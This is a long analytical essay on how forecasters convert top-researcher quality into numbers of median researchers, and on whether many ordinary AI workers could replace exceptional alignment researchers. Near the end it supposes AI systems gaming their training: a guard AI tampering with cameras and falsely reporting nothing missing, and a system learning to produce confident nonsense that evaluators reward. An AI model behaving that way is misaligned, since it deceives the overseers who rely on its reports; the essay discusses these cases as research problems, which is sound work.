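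Pay also reflects more than research ability. Some stars know the results of expensive experiments that a rival would otherwise have to repeat, and many manage teams. Companies that believe they are racing for an enormous prize may pay almost anything for a small advantage, and Epoch AI mentions Meta's reported offers of $100 million. Epoch AI knows of no good way to measure researcher quality directly, so it cannot say how much of the pay gap each cause explains.

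The superstar effect would lower the estimate of how much better a top researcher is, but not necessarily the exchange rate between top and ordinary researchers. The effect depends on quantity being a poor substitute for quality, so ten ordinary researchers might still be unable to replace one who is only slightly better.

### Applying the ratios to alignment research

One could defend counting a top researcher as about 5 median ones based on programmers' working times, 10 or more based on Shockley's papers and patents, or 30 based on pay at AI companies. These figures describe different groups of people, and the ratio depends on the group. Suppose output across a field is lognormal with σ = 1, so the best person in a thousand produces 22 times as much as the median. If a company hires only from the top 1% of that field, its own best in a thousand will produce only about five times as much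 as its median employee, because that employee is far more productive than the field's median.

None of these studies measured progress in alignment, and the usual counts could rank alignment researchers inaccurately. A researcher who proves that a popular test for deception doesn't work might publish one paper and save the field years of effort. A colleague who publishes ten papers that rely on the test would appear ten times as productive by paper count.

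## Exchange rates between median and top researchers in AI forecasts

Forecasters who model automated AI research have to estimate how much faster a company would advance if its AI researchers matched its best people instead of its median ones. They can't get this ratio from records of papers and pay, so they have asked researchers for estimates and built the answers into formulas. Much of this work comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, a detailed scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. The estimates concern research that makes AI more capable, so using them for alignment requires assuming that alignment researchers differ from one another about as much.

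### The milestones and the people behind them

The AI 2027 forecast divides the automation of research into milestones and defines each by comparison with the staff of a leading AI company. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) gave the original definitions. The group changed some of them in its later model, introduced in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (December 2025).

| Milestone | Human standard in AI 2027 | Human standard in the AI Futures Model |
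|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) or automated coder (AI Futures Model) | The company's best coder, at 30 times the speed, with 30 agents for every human researcher | The company's whole coding staff, working without AI |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The company's best researcher, with the same speed and numbers | A staff in which everyone has the research taste of the best researcher |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Above the best researcher by twice the gap between the median and the best | The same |

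A superhuman coder only has to carry out experiments, so people may still need to choose them and interpret the results. The later model's automated coder is a lower standard. It has to replace a company's entire coding staff using 5% of the company's computing power, and could do so with many copies that are each weaker than a good human coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

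"Twice the gap" in the last row refers to multiples. If the best researcher is 3 times as good as the median, a superintelligent researcher is 3 × 3 = 9 times as good as the best.

Kokotajlo and Lifland also expected the company in their scenario to run 200,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, equivalent to 50,000 agents each working 30 times as fast as the best humans. By the headcount formula, that is 1.5 million top researchers. But they expected this workforce to improve AI software only 25 times as fast as the company's human staff would have, and the human staff in the calculation numbered fewer than 2,000. In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the forecast influenced the spacing of the scenario's milestones but otherwise mainly explained the team's reasoning.

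### What eight researchers said about their colleagues

The 25-fold speedup depends partly on how much more the best researchers contribute than median ones. To estimate this, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who worked, or had worked, as researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They asked, roughly, how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as its best person rather than its median person. Eight people answered between November 2024 and March 2025, and their median answer was 6.25 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed 4 before they saw the replies.

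The median answer for research taste alone was 3.25. If the advantages of taste and other skills multiply, the other skills, mostly engineering, account for the remaining factor of about 1.9.

A real company has neither an all-median nor an all-best staff. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that it lies halfway between the two in multiples:

√6.25 = 2.5

Under the halfway assumption, a real company would go 2.5 times as fast if everyone matched its best researcher, and at 40% of its actual speed if everyone matched its median one. None of the eight respondents supplied the 2.5 figure, and Kokotajlo and Lifland gave it a 90% interval from 1.25 to 5.

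The relevant figure is 2.5 when comparing top-grade AI with today's human staff, because that staff already includes some excellent people, and 6.25 when estimating a company's gain from upgrading its AI workforce from median to top grade.

The evidence for both is weak. The respondents were friends of people who forecast rapid AI progress, and they were guessing about companies that don't exist. They could compare colleagues only as they had seen them, with whatever computers, assistants and reputations each had. The question also leaves open whether "the best" means one outstanding person or the best person at each kind of work.

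In one of the two calculations where they used the 2.5, Kokotajlo and Lifland started with the human staff and changed it step by step. Making everyone 30 times as fast speeds up progress only about 7 times, because the computers that run the experiments are no faster. Having 30 times as many researchers adds a factor of 3, and raising everyone to the best researcher's level adds the 2.5. The product is about 52, which they roughly halved to 26 because copies of one AI would share the same blind spots. In this calculation, raising the quality of the staff is worth almost as much as multiplying its size by 30.

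The other calculation used the interviews in which Forethought asked five researchers to imagine 30 fast copies of each employee. On average, the researchers expected AI progress to be about 5 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the effect on software alone, since about half of recent progress came from larger computers, then multiplied by 2.5 to get about 25. Both calculations use the same 2.5, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

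They also tried listing every way in which superhuman researchers could help, such as running smaller experiments and stopping bad ones early. This gave a 417-fold speedup, which they rejected as too high. The list included a factor of 2 to 8 for better research taste from having more researchers, and a factor of 1.5 to 5 for taste of higher quality. These ranges overlap, so even within this one forecast it was unclear whether many researchers thinking about an experiment would choose better than a few excellent ones.

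### Research taste as a multiplier

The AI Futures Model puts more weight on taste. Its central equation is

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is the rate at which a company runs experiments. It depends on the company's coding labor and computing power. Research taste is the value the company gets from each experiment. With twice the taste, a company learns as much from 50 experiments as it would otherwise learn from 100.

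Taste multiplies the value of the other research work because a better choice of experiment helps even when the rest of the work is slow. Kokotajlo and Lifland made this argument in 2025. Suppose researchers spend half their time implementing experiments, and an AI system can't speed up that part. If the system only saved time on the other half, it could at most double the pace of research. But if it also chose experiments that were each worth three times as much, the pace would at least triple.

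According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, human taste follows a lognormal distribution. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and the researcher at the 99.9th percentile, the best in a thousand, has 3.7. That person is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by

3.7^(1/3.09) ≈ 1.5

A researcher one standard deviation above the median, better than about 84% of colleagues, therefore gets 1.5 times as much from each experiment, and one who is two standard deviations above gets 2.3 times as much. This spread is slightly narrower than Prechelt's data on programmers' working times imply, and much narrower than the spread in scientists' papers.

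A survey of 12 people offers some support for the shape of this distribution. The model's developers used it to compare the gain per standard deviation between the 90th percentile and the best researcher with the average gain per standard deviation between the median and the best. The typical ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they were thinking of 100. A lognormal distribution would give exactly 1. The developers advise great caution about such a small survey. It also tests only whether the gain per standard deviation is constant, which could be true whether the top researcher's taste was 3.7 or 10.

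The model extends the same steps beyond the human range. A superintelligent researcher, who is above the best person by twice the gap between the median and top researchers, would have a taste of 3.7³, or about 51. One reader had no idea whether a mind nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. The developers replied that in the full model, taste grows more slowly as it nears an upper limit, and that equal steps are a good approximation around the human range.

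### The company as an average

The model computes a company's taste as the mean of its researchers' taste. If a company of 1,000 median researchers replaces one of them with someone whose taste is 3.7, the average rises from 1 to 1.0027, so the company gets 0.27% more from its experiments.

The same reader objected that this is too little, because the best few people in a company can set research directions for everyone else. A developer agreed that the mean was a simplification. The team had planned to try another way of combining people's taste but ran out of time. A realistic version would need to track how much computing power each person or AI system controls, which would make the model much more complicated. The model also leaves out any benefit from humans and AI systems having different kinds of taste.

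The mean also conflicts with the halfway assumption in the earlier forecast. Under the model's distribution, average taste in a real company is only about 9% better than in an all-median one, and an all-top staff would be 3.4 times as good as the real staff. If the real company were halfway between all-median and all-top, it would be 1.9 times as good as an all-median company, and an all-top company would be 1.9 times as good as it. The halfway assumption therefore implies that the best people already there have much more influence, without explaining how they exert it.

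The choice greatly affects how much median-grade AI is worth. In the model, AI systems replace the humans whose taste is worse than theirs. An AI system with exactly median taste would replace the lower half of the staff and raise average taste from 1.09 to about 1.23, a gain of 12%. Running a million more copies would not raise it further. An AI system with the taste of the best researcher in a thousand would raise the average to 3.7.

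### Turning quality into numbers

An exchange rate has to express this gain in quality as a number of people. Suppose the pace of research is

pace = q × N^λ

where N is the number of researchers, q is their quality relative to the median, and λ is the parallel exponent, which is below 1 when extra researchers help less and less. A company with N top researchers has a pace of q × N^λ, and a company with M median researchers has a pace of M^λ. The two are equal when

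M / N = q^(1/λ)

The AI Futures Model sets λ at about 0.5 for coding labor, so having 100 times as many coders is worth the same as having coders who work 10 times as fast. At that value, a top researcher with a taste of 3.7 is worth 3.7², or about 14, median researchers. The exchange rate is higher than the gain in quality because the pace of work rises less than proportionally with the number of people. If it rose proportionally, λ would be 1 and the exchange rate would be 3.7.

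Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, expect adding researchers to help even less. They use one exponent of 0.6 because people working in parallel are less efficient, and another of 0.5 because experiments also need computing power. These multiply to 0.3, so 30 times as many researchers make software progress only 2.8 times as fast. The table applies both exponents to the estimates above.

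| Change in the staff | Gain in pace | Equivalent increase in numbers, exponent 0.5 | Equivalent increase in numbers, exponent 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a company's actual staff to all best | 2.5 times | 6 times | 21 times |
| From median taste to one-in-a-thousand taste | 3.7 times | 14 times | 78 times |
| From all median to all best | 6.25 times | 39 times | 450 times |

These rates apply when a company replaces its whole staff, and the rate for one person can be very different. In the company of 1,000 median researchers, replacing one median researcher with a top one raises the pace by 0.27%. Adding one median researcher increases the staff by 0.1%, which raises the pace by about half that, or 0.05%, when λ is 0.5. Matching the top researcher would therefore take 5.4 additional median researchers plus the one who was replaced, so the top researcher is worth 6.4 median ones.

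Suppose instead that the new hire chooses every experiment the company runs. The whole company then has a taste of 3.7, and without the new hire it would need about 12,700 additional median researchers to reach the same pace. The exchange rate for the same person rises from about 6 to about 12,700 only because more people follow that person's choices. This is an extreme case, since nobody could choose every experiment for 1,000 people equally well. But a forecast's exchange rate of 14 also depends on some assumption about who directs whom.

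### When no number of coders is enough

Under the simple formula, a company can reach any pace of research by adding people. In the AI Futures Model, even unlimited coding labor can't raise the pace past a ceiling if computing power stays the same, because coders need computers to run experiments. The developers' 90% interval for this ceiling is 2 to 201 times the present pace.

If the ceiling is 2, an infinite number of coders would double the pace, while giving everyone top taste would multiply it by 3.7. No number of coders could match that gain, so the exchange rate is infinite, as it is for any ceiling below 3.7.

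The rate can also be far above 14 when the ceiling is higher. Relative to today, and with computing power fixed, throughput in the model is

throughput = (a + (1 − a) × N^(λρ))^(1/ρ)

N is now the number of coders as a multiple of today's. The substitution parameter ρ, which has a median value of −0.155 in the model, describes how well labor can make up for a shortage of computing power. The share a follows from the ceiling, which equals a^(1/ρ). A ceiling of 20, the geometric midpoint of the developers' interval, gives a share of 0.63. Raising throughput by a factor of 3.7 then takes about 6,600 times as many coders. Even with a ceiling of 201, it takes about 170 times as many. The rate of 14 applies only if computing power never limits the work, so it is the lowest the model allows at λ = 0.5.

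Alignment research may depend less on computing power. Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll in which six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their computing power. The median answer was 60% of their present speed, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered to 40% for researchers at leading AI companies, whose work seemed to need more. If the six are typical, extra alignment workers would run short of computing power later, and the exchange rate would be closer to 14, unless a shortage of good ideas held up the work instead.

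### What changed in 2026

The developers have since revised the model several times. In their first update of 2026, Kokotajlo reduced the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This change and faster progress on METR's tasks moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In a later update from the AI Futures Project, Lifland raised his estimate of the taste of the best researcher in a thousand from 3.7 to 4, after seeing results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research. Kokotajlo's estimate was already 4, and Brendan Halstead, the third forecaster, chose 4.35. With λ at 0.5, the exchange rate is 14 for a taste of 3.7, 16 for 4, and 19 for 4.35. These differences are small compared with the effect of the ceiling.

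Lifland also raised his estimate of how quickly AI taste improves as models become more capable. Faster improvement would shorten the period in which AI workers have only median taste, so the exchange rate between median and top researchers would matter for less time. Test results differ on how close AI taste is to that of human experts. Halstead cites early P-Zero results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Baig, Joren and Benton found that the best model they tested predicted experienced safety researchers' preferences between proposals 60% of the time, compared with 77% for experienced safety researchers.

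The same update lowered the forecast probability of very fast progress by accounting for training time. A company that finds a better training method has to train a new model before its AI researchers improve, and the earlier version of the forecasting model skipped this step. The developers also added ways to estimate when the automated coder will arrive, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, so the forecast no longer depends on time horizons alone.

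METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) starts from the AI Futures Model but doesn't treat taste as a separate skill. Its median forecast is that AI will do more than 99% of AI research and development by late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. A forecast of rapid automation therefore doesn't need an estimate of the gap between median and top researchers, though a plan that depends on a certain number of top researchers still needs one.

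### Davidson's parallel equivalents

Tom Davidson of Forethought takes the opposite approach to the AI Futures Model and expresses every improvement as a number of workers. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a more capable AI system counts as two copies of the old one if it speeds up research as much as a second copy would. Faster thinking is converted into copies in the same way.

This seems to require a number of ordinary people who could replace a genius, and Davidson accepts that there may be no such number. His solution is to make only small comparisons. He asks how many average researchers would speed up progress as much as one who is slightly better than average, and then assumes that later steps are worth the same. In his illustration, an improvement of one standard deviation equals 3 times as many researchers, and both raise the pace 1.5 times:

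1 standard deviation = 3 × researchers = 1.5 × pace

Two standard deviations are then equivalent to 9 times as many researchers and 2.25 times the pace. The best researcher in a thousand is 3.09 standard deviations above average, which is equivalent to about 30 times as many researchers and 3.5 times the pace, close to the 3.7 in the AI Futures Model. A genius who made research go 10 times as fast would be 5.7 standard deviations above average, equivalent to about 500 times as many researchers.

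Davidson's method converts quality into copies and assumes that additional copies keep helping by the same proportion without limit. Both assumptions are unrealistic, but he hopes that they roughly cancel out. Real copies would stop helping at some point, but most of the "copies" in the calculation stand for smarter researchers, who might not. The 500 is therefore useful for calculating a future pace of research, but a company can't treat it as a hiring target, and Davidson doesn't claim that a staff 500 times as large would keep up with the genius.

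The method works as long as each step in quality is worth as much as the one before. Davidson suspects that steps near the top are worth more, because the best researcher can find ideas that nobody else has been able to find. The AI Futures Model's developers object to using parallel workers as the unit, calling them "a much less natural unit" than the quality of research taste. Their objection is persuasive when the conversion gives large numbers, because nobody has observed a research team 500 times as large working on the same problem with the same computers.

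Davidson checked his assumptions against the AI 2027 survey. His model measures AI progress in effective compute, the computing power that would be needed to train an equally capable AI system with older methods. His preferred values implied that 10 times as much effective compute would make AI researchers good enough to speed up research by a factor of 4, while the survey results suggested a factor of only 2.2.

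The lower figure also uses an estimate from Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, in which Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI system up 20-fold in the ranking of human professionals. It might go from 1,000th best to 50th best, for example. Davidson and Houlden assume that the median technical employee of a leading AI company is about the 1,000th best in the world. Rising from there to first place takes

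log 1,000 / log 20 ≈ 2.3

tenfold increases. If the whole climb makes research 6.25 times as fast, each tenfold increase contributes a factor of 6.25^(1/2.3), or about 2.2.

Davidson originally used 2.5 instead of 6.25, which gives a factor of only 1.5. Davidson corrected this after a reader pointed out that 2.5 compares the best researchers with a company's actual staff, whereas the calculation was about improving a uniform AI workforce. The lower factor also implied, oddly, that doubling effective compute to make the researchers smarter would raise the pace by 13%, less than the 23% that Davidson and Houlden's exponents give for running twice as many copies. With the corrected factor, smarter researchers raise the pace by 27%.

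The corrected 2.2 is still well below 4. Part of the remaining gap exists because, in Greenblatt's estimate, some of the extra effective compute goes to running 3 times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed. If all of it went into quality, the researchers would rank even higher. But both sides of the comparison rest on guesses, and the survey side depends on the same eight people.

### Forecasts of what parity would bring

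In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot survey on what would follow if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. They asked 8 people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting world events. The main question was whether AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029, meaning that effective compute would grow at least as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

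Without any assumption about AI abilities, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When participants assumed that AI systems did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, but the experts' rose only to 20.5%. Both groups thought they would learn little if AI systems beat humans on RE-Bench's day-long tasks, partly because many already expected this.

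The experts changed their forecasts more when they assumed that a panel of specialists agreed AI could replace human researchers. Under that assumption, they thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, though some superforecasters remained much more doubtful. The experts evidently saw a large difference between AI outperforming researchers on a project and AI being able to do their whole job.

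Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast is far more aggressive. By their own conversion, software progress 25 times as fast would make overall AI progress about 12 times as fast, which is four times the acceleration the pilot asked about. The 2029 deadline may explain some of the difference, since a participant could expect a large acceleration after that date. METR also warns that the sample was small, the experts were not typical of AI specialists, and answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more.

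## Whether many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one

Most exchange rates in AI forecasts assume that enough median researchers could do the work of a top one. Several people who have spent years on alignment think no number would be enough. If they are right, a company might run a million median AI researchers and make hardly any progress toward aligning a superintelligence.

### How quality and numbers combine

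Suppose a company has N ordinary researchers and S exceptional ones. Quality and numbers are substitutes if

progress = N + k × S

where k is fixed. Each exceptional researcher is then worth k ordinary ones, and the company could replace all its best people by hiring enough others.

Quality and numbers are complements if each makes the other more useful, for example if

progress = √(N × S)

A company with 100 ordinary researchers and 4 exceptional ones then needs 33 more ordinary researchers to make up for losing one of the 4. It needs another 67 after losing a second and another 200 after losing a third, and no number of ordinary researchers can make up for losing the fourth.

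Quality is a threshold if researchers contribute only when they are good enough:

progress = number of researchers with q ≥ q*

Here q is a researcher's quality and q* is the minimum quality needed for the problem. Only researchers above the minimum count, and they count in full however small the margin, so a million researchers just below it achieve nothing.

A threshold of ability, below which a researcher has no chance of finding an idea, is easy to confuse with a very small chance of finding it. Suppose an exceptional researcher has a 1 in 10 chance of finding a certain idea in a year, and an ordinary researcher has a chance p of 1 in 10,000. If N ordinary researchers search independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, so about 1,050 of them match the exceptional one. If p is zero, adding more ordinary researchers doesn't help. In a field of 300 ordinary researchers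 the two cases look alike, because even with the small chance, they would take about 33 years on average to find the idea. The difference matters greatly for a company with millions of AI workers, provided the workers don't all try the same things.

### The argument from rare insight

The argument against relying on large numbers of researchers is that progress on alignment depends on a few hard ideas that only rare people can find. On this view, adding ordinary researchers barely raises the chance that someone will find them, so median-grade AI labor counts for little, however much of it a company can run.

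Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the harshest version of this argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*. He writes that a billion dollars spent on AI safety would produce mostly noise and drown out the little progress others were making. In his view, almost everyone in the field picks problems on which they can appear to succeed, and the field can't recognize real progress. He doesn't think paying proven geniuses from other subjects $5 million apiece would help much either. He argues that they made their names in fields where results quickly show who is right, and that they may do worse without that feedback. They also probably don't know where the real difficulties lie, and their funders can't judge the work.

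Yudkowsky's test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written his list of dangers without prompting. He says nobody else wrote one, although he had tried hard to find a replacement for himself. The test is a poor measure of research ability, since a brilliant researcher who disagreed with him about the dangers would fail it. He acknowledges that someone may have known everything on the list but been unable to write it up. He also says that talented young people who have done the reading are more likely to make core contributions than a random person, so he doesn't treat ability as all or nothing.

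In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, imagines two newcomers to show how a field could grow without making progress. Alice works on getting AI systems to reveal what they know, realizes after a few months that she is getting nowhere, and leaves for another field. Bob works on having AI systems debate each other, gets small but tangible results, and keeps his funding. Bob's results may be useless, but funders can see them, and hardly anyone can measure whether they make superintelligence safer. Over time the field fills with people like Bob, and doubling the budget mostly doubles their number.

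Wentworth thinks people also turn away from the hard problems because they don't see how to start. In his experience, the people who do see how have roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, and the student clubs that supply many recruits don't select for that. He is describing a threshold, but a far lower one than Yudkowsky's, since physics departments employ many such people.

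Wentworth's essay assumes that most alignment researchers work on the wrong problems, and refers readers elsewhere for the arguments. One reviewer replied that much of this work sensibly addresses problems that people can make progress on, and that Wentworth had misjudged the technical background of people in a leading training program. Another commenter pointed out that most work in many fields is poor, while a few people do good work anyway. If so, the number of researchers would be a poor measure of progress, but it wouldn't mean the field had failed.

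In *The Median Researcher Problem*, Wentworth argues that ordinary researchers can harm a field because they are numerous enough to decide which ideas spread. If most of them understand statistics badly, bad statistics will spread even though the best researchers know better. Commenters objected that median researchers often follow people who are visibly better. This objection is strongest in fields with clear tests of success, where an engineer, for example, can prove a design by flying it, whether or not most colleagues agree with it. It applies less to the parts of alignment that lack such tests.

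### Why money hasn't bought the ideas

If exceptional researchers exist, a rich company could try to hire them or train AI systems to imitate them. Wentworth argues in *When Money Is Abundant, Knowledge Is The Real Wealth* (2020) that buyers can't pay for expertise they can't recognize. For example, Jeff Bezos could perhaps fund a cure for cancer with a billion dollars, but he can't distinguish the person who knows how to develop one from the thousands who wrongly believe they do.

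*Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) applies this to AI labor. A developer who trains a system by rewarding good alignment research has to be able to recognize it. If the developer rewards confident nonsense, the system will learn to produce it, and nobody will notice that anything needs correcting. Wentworth expects the developer's ignorance, more than any weakness in the AI, to be the main obstacle.

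The usual reply is that people can recognize many ideas they couldn't have had themselves. A reviewer of the essay adds that if this were mostly false, even someone who had solved alignment couldn't convince anyone. This is a good reply to the strongest version of Wentworth's claim, but it leaves open how much expertise a judge needs. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that automated work is also hard to judge in other sciences and in research on making AI more capable, so companies will put a lot of effort into solving the problem. But he warns that mistakes in those fields may matter less, and that the solutions may arrive too late for alignment.

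### Whether alignment depends on a few hard ideas

Leike and others reject the starting point because they expect much of alignment to be experimental work that an organization can divide into many pieces. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* bases this view on the history of deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems. Nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often from crude tricks and intuitions rather than sophisticated theory, and the essay predicts the same for aligning these systems.

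Crude tricks did work in deep learning, but they worked because researchers could see at once whether a model's score had improved. Researchers have no such score for whether a system much smarter than they are is trustworthy. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* suggests getting around this by automating the research that experiments or formal proofs can check, then using it to help automate the conceptual research. Wentworth lists a similar hope, that near-term AI will solve the harder problems, among the excuses people give for working on easy ones. He may be right about their motives, but the plan could still work.

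Yudkowsky's own example is less discouraging than he intends. Most early neural networks used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that sets how strongly each artificial neuron responds. *AGI Ruin* points out that researchers took decades to discover, test and popularize a simpler function, the ReLU. Yudkowsky fears that alignment also has simple solutions that nobody will find in time. But a team of median engineers with enough computers could test hundreds of alternatives to the sigmoid and see from the networks' scores which worked best, so the long delay doesn't show that the idea was beyond ordinary researchers.

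He also says that human scientists could solve alignment if they had 100 years and unlimited retries. AI labor could do the equivalent of 100 years of research, but it can't provide retries if the first failure with a superintelligence is fatal. A large AI workforce would therefore remove only part of his objection.

### Ordinary scientists and great advances

Scholars of science have argued over a similar question for decades. The Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science owes much of its progress to people who were "astoundingly mediocre, and even less than mediocre" (translation printed in The Spectator, 1972). The view that great advances rest on a mass of modest work became known as the Ortega hypothesis. The rival Newton hypothesis, named after Isaac Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants, holds that a few scientists produce nearly everything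 that matters.

The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole studied this question in physics in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). According to Nintil's *Newton hypothesis*, a review of the dispute, they took the most cited paper of each of 84 physicists and examined the work it cited. They concluded that relatively few physicists produce the work that later discoveries build on. Even minor papers drew disproportionately on the work of eminent scientists. The Spectator wrote that the Coles had "demolished" Ortega's idea.

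Bornmann, de Moya Anegón and Leydesdorff (2010), in *Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?*, ran a much larger test. They ranked about 870,000 papers from 2003, and the 9.8 million references in them, by how often each was cited. In all four broad fields, papers in the top 1% cited other top papers more often than middling papers did, whereas Ortega's view implies that both groups would draw on middling work equally. The difference between the groups was large in the life and health sciences and much smaller in the physical and social sciences.

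To check whether scientists simply cite papers that are already famous, Bornmann and colleagues repeated the analysis using only references to papers from 2002, which were too new for anyone to know how famous they would become. The results hardly changed. *Status drives how we cite* (2020), a study of thousands of authors, supports the same view. It found that the most cited papers influenced other researchers even more than their citation counts suggest. Authors also read these papers more carefully and often found them through people they knew, so the influence may reflect status as well as quality.

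Some evidence supports Ortega's side. *Rise of the Rest* (2014) defined the ten most cited journals in each subject as elite and counted how many of the subject's 1,000 most cited papers appeared elsewhere. In a typical subject, the number rose from 149 in 1995 to 245 in 2013. But a leading scientist can publish in a minor journal, so the finding is stronger evidence about journals than about people. Chhabra and Iyengar (2017), in *How Does Knowledge Come By?*, consider the dispute unsettled and list reasons to distrust citations, such as authors citing friends and famous names out of courtesy or copying references from other papers without reading the cited work.

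The citation studies show that influence is very unequal, but they don't show that ordinary scientists were unnecessary. Even in the physical sciences as a whole, fewer than one reference in five went to a paper in the top 1%, and Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that top papers also cite many middling ones. Nobody knows whether the top papers could have been written without that work. Citations also leave out the technicians and assistants that experimental science needs.

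Chan and colleagues expect that AI progress would slow dramatically if companies had a tenth as many researchers. This seems right, but a random cut would also remove nine-tenths of the best people. A better test would remove only the ordinary researchers. The deaths of star life scientists provide the opposite test, since they remove the best researchers and leave the others. Newcomers then published important papers in the stars' subfields, though some of those newcomers may have been exceptional too.

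### Many banal improvements

Ryan Greenblatt thinks ordinary work could achieve a great deal if it were fast and cheap enough. He was discussing AI capabilities research, in a debate over whether AI systems could make researchers as productive as if they all worked ten times as fast. He suggested that the systems might manage this by doing many fairly banal things extremely quickly. They could write and run experiments, and make each one cheaper and easier to set up. They wouldn't need much taste or knowledge of the company if their other advantages made up for the lack.

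Greenblatt's minimum was a worker about as good as the median engineer an AI company hires, or slightly better, and by "banal" he didn't mean easy. He estimated that 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, would cost about $400,000 a year if each ran a quarter of the time, which is comparable to one employee's salary. That model didn't meet his minimum, but the calculation shows how cheap it could become to run many copies of one that did.

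His opponent replied that AI companies had plenty of money and would already have hired more mid-level engineers if they needed them. On this view, research is limited by computing power and by the decisions of a few senior people, and faster engineering might double its pace but not multiply it by ten. Greenblatt answered that no company can hire good engineers who work for almost nothing, around the clock and at ten times human speed. His argument is stronger here, because ten ordinary engineers can't finish a long series of dependent steps in a tenth of the time. The opponent's point about senior decisions is harder to answer, especially in alignment, where choosing the right experiment may be most of the problem.

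### Picking the fruit within reach

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe a case in which numbers help a lot and then suddenly stop helping. A robot picks apples faster and more cheaply than a person but can reach only the lower branches. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the amount left after some spending is

apples left = h × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − h) × e^(−r_H x_H)

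Here h is the share of apples the robot can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on humans and AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples per unit of spending.

Suppose the agents can reach 40% of the apples, and that r_A is 5 and r_H is 0.3, with spending in millions of dollars. The first million spent on agents alone picks 39.7% of the apples, and the second picks 0.3%. A million spent on people alone picks only 26%, but a second million picks another 19%, which puts the people ahead. The company does best to spend on agents until

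x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln[h(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − h) r_H)]

which is about $470,000 here, and to spend everything after that on people. The headcount formula would credit the agents' second million with as many researcher-years as the first.

Cunningham and Shetty estimate that, as of March 2026, agents could improve leading algorithms by about as much as a week of professional work, though elsewhere in the same essay they say about a month. Running the agent twice doesn't double the progress, because the first run has already found the improvements that the agent can reach. A stronger model can find harder improvements and produce another jump. The estimate may already be out of date, since Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August.

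A public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible illustrates the difference in depth. Human researchers devised a new training method, Muon, that cut training time by 21%, while two AI-assisted entries each cut it by about 1%. But small gains can add up. When the researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a similar problem for two days, it tried about 700 changes and found about 20 that together gave an 11% improvement, as we would expect if Greenblatt's argument is right.

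In *Does AI speed up research?* (2026), Sanjana Iyer and a co-author infer from the apple-picking model that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas. The model can't establish this, because it assumes that some apples are out of reach. It also leaves out how one human discovery can bring many smaller ones within an agent's reach. If that happens often, exceptional people and ordinary AI workers are complements, and a good idea is more valuable to a company with a large workforce to exploit it.

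### A training fix and a missing concept

Whether many ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one depends on the task. Suppose a company wants to stop its model from flattering users and has a reliable test for flattery. An ordinary researcher finds a change to the training that removes a tenth of the remaining flattery. If seven such changes work together, they leave 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the original flattery, which is slightly better than a brilliant method that halves it. For this task, enough ordinary researchers can replace an exceptional one, at least until the easy changes run out.

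Wentworth's Alice failed to solve a different kind of problem. Suppose an AI system guards a building and can tamper with the cameras so that a theft doesn't show. Its developers want it to report what it knows, but they can check its reports only against the cameras. A training score based on the cameras would reward the system for saying that nothing is missing, even when it knows something is. A thousand engineers could keep raising that score without making the reports any more honest. They lack a way to reward honesty that doesn't depend on the cameras, and seven partial ideas don't add up to a solution the way seven training fixes add up to an improvement. Adding researchers helps only if each has some chance of finding the whole idea and somebody can recognize it.

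Much alignment research falls between these extremes. To build a new test for deception, someone first has to decide what would count as evidence of it. Ordinary researchers can then write thousands of test cases and run them on many models. One good decision might keep a hundred researchers busy for a year, but a thousand more would have little to do until the next decision.

For work that requires a minimum level of ability, a small improvement in the AI systems can matter more than any increase in their number. If Wentworth is right that the hard problems need someone at the level of a physics postdoc, a million AI researchers slightly below that level would contribute nothing to those problems. Once a better model reaches that level, the same computers could supply hundreds of thousands of useful researchers at once.

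## Identical copies, speed and the limits of working in parallel

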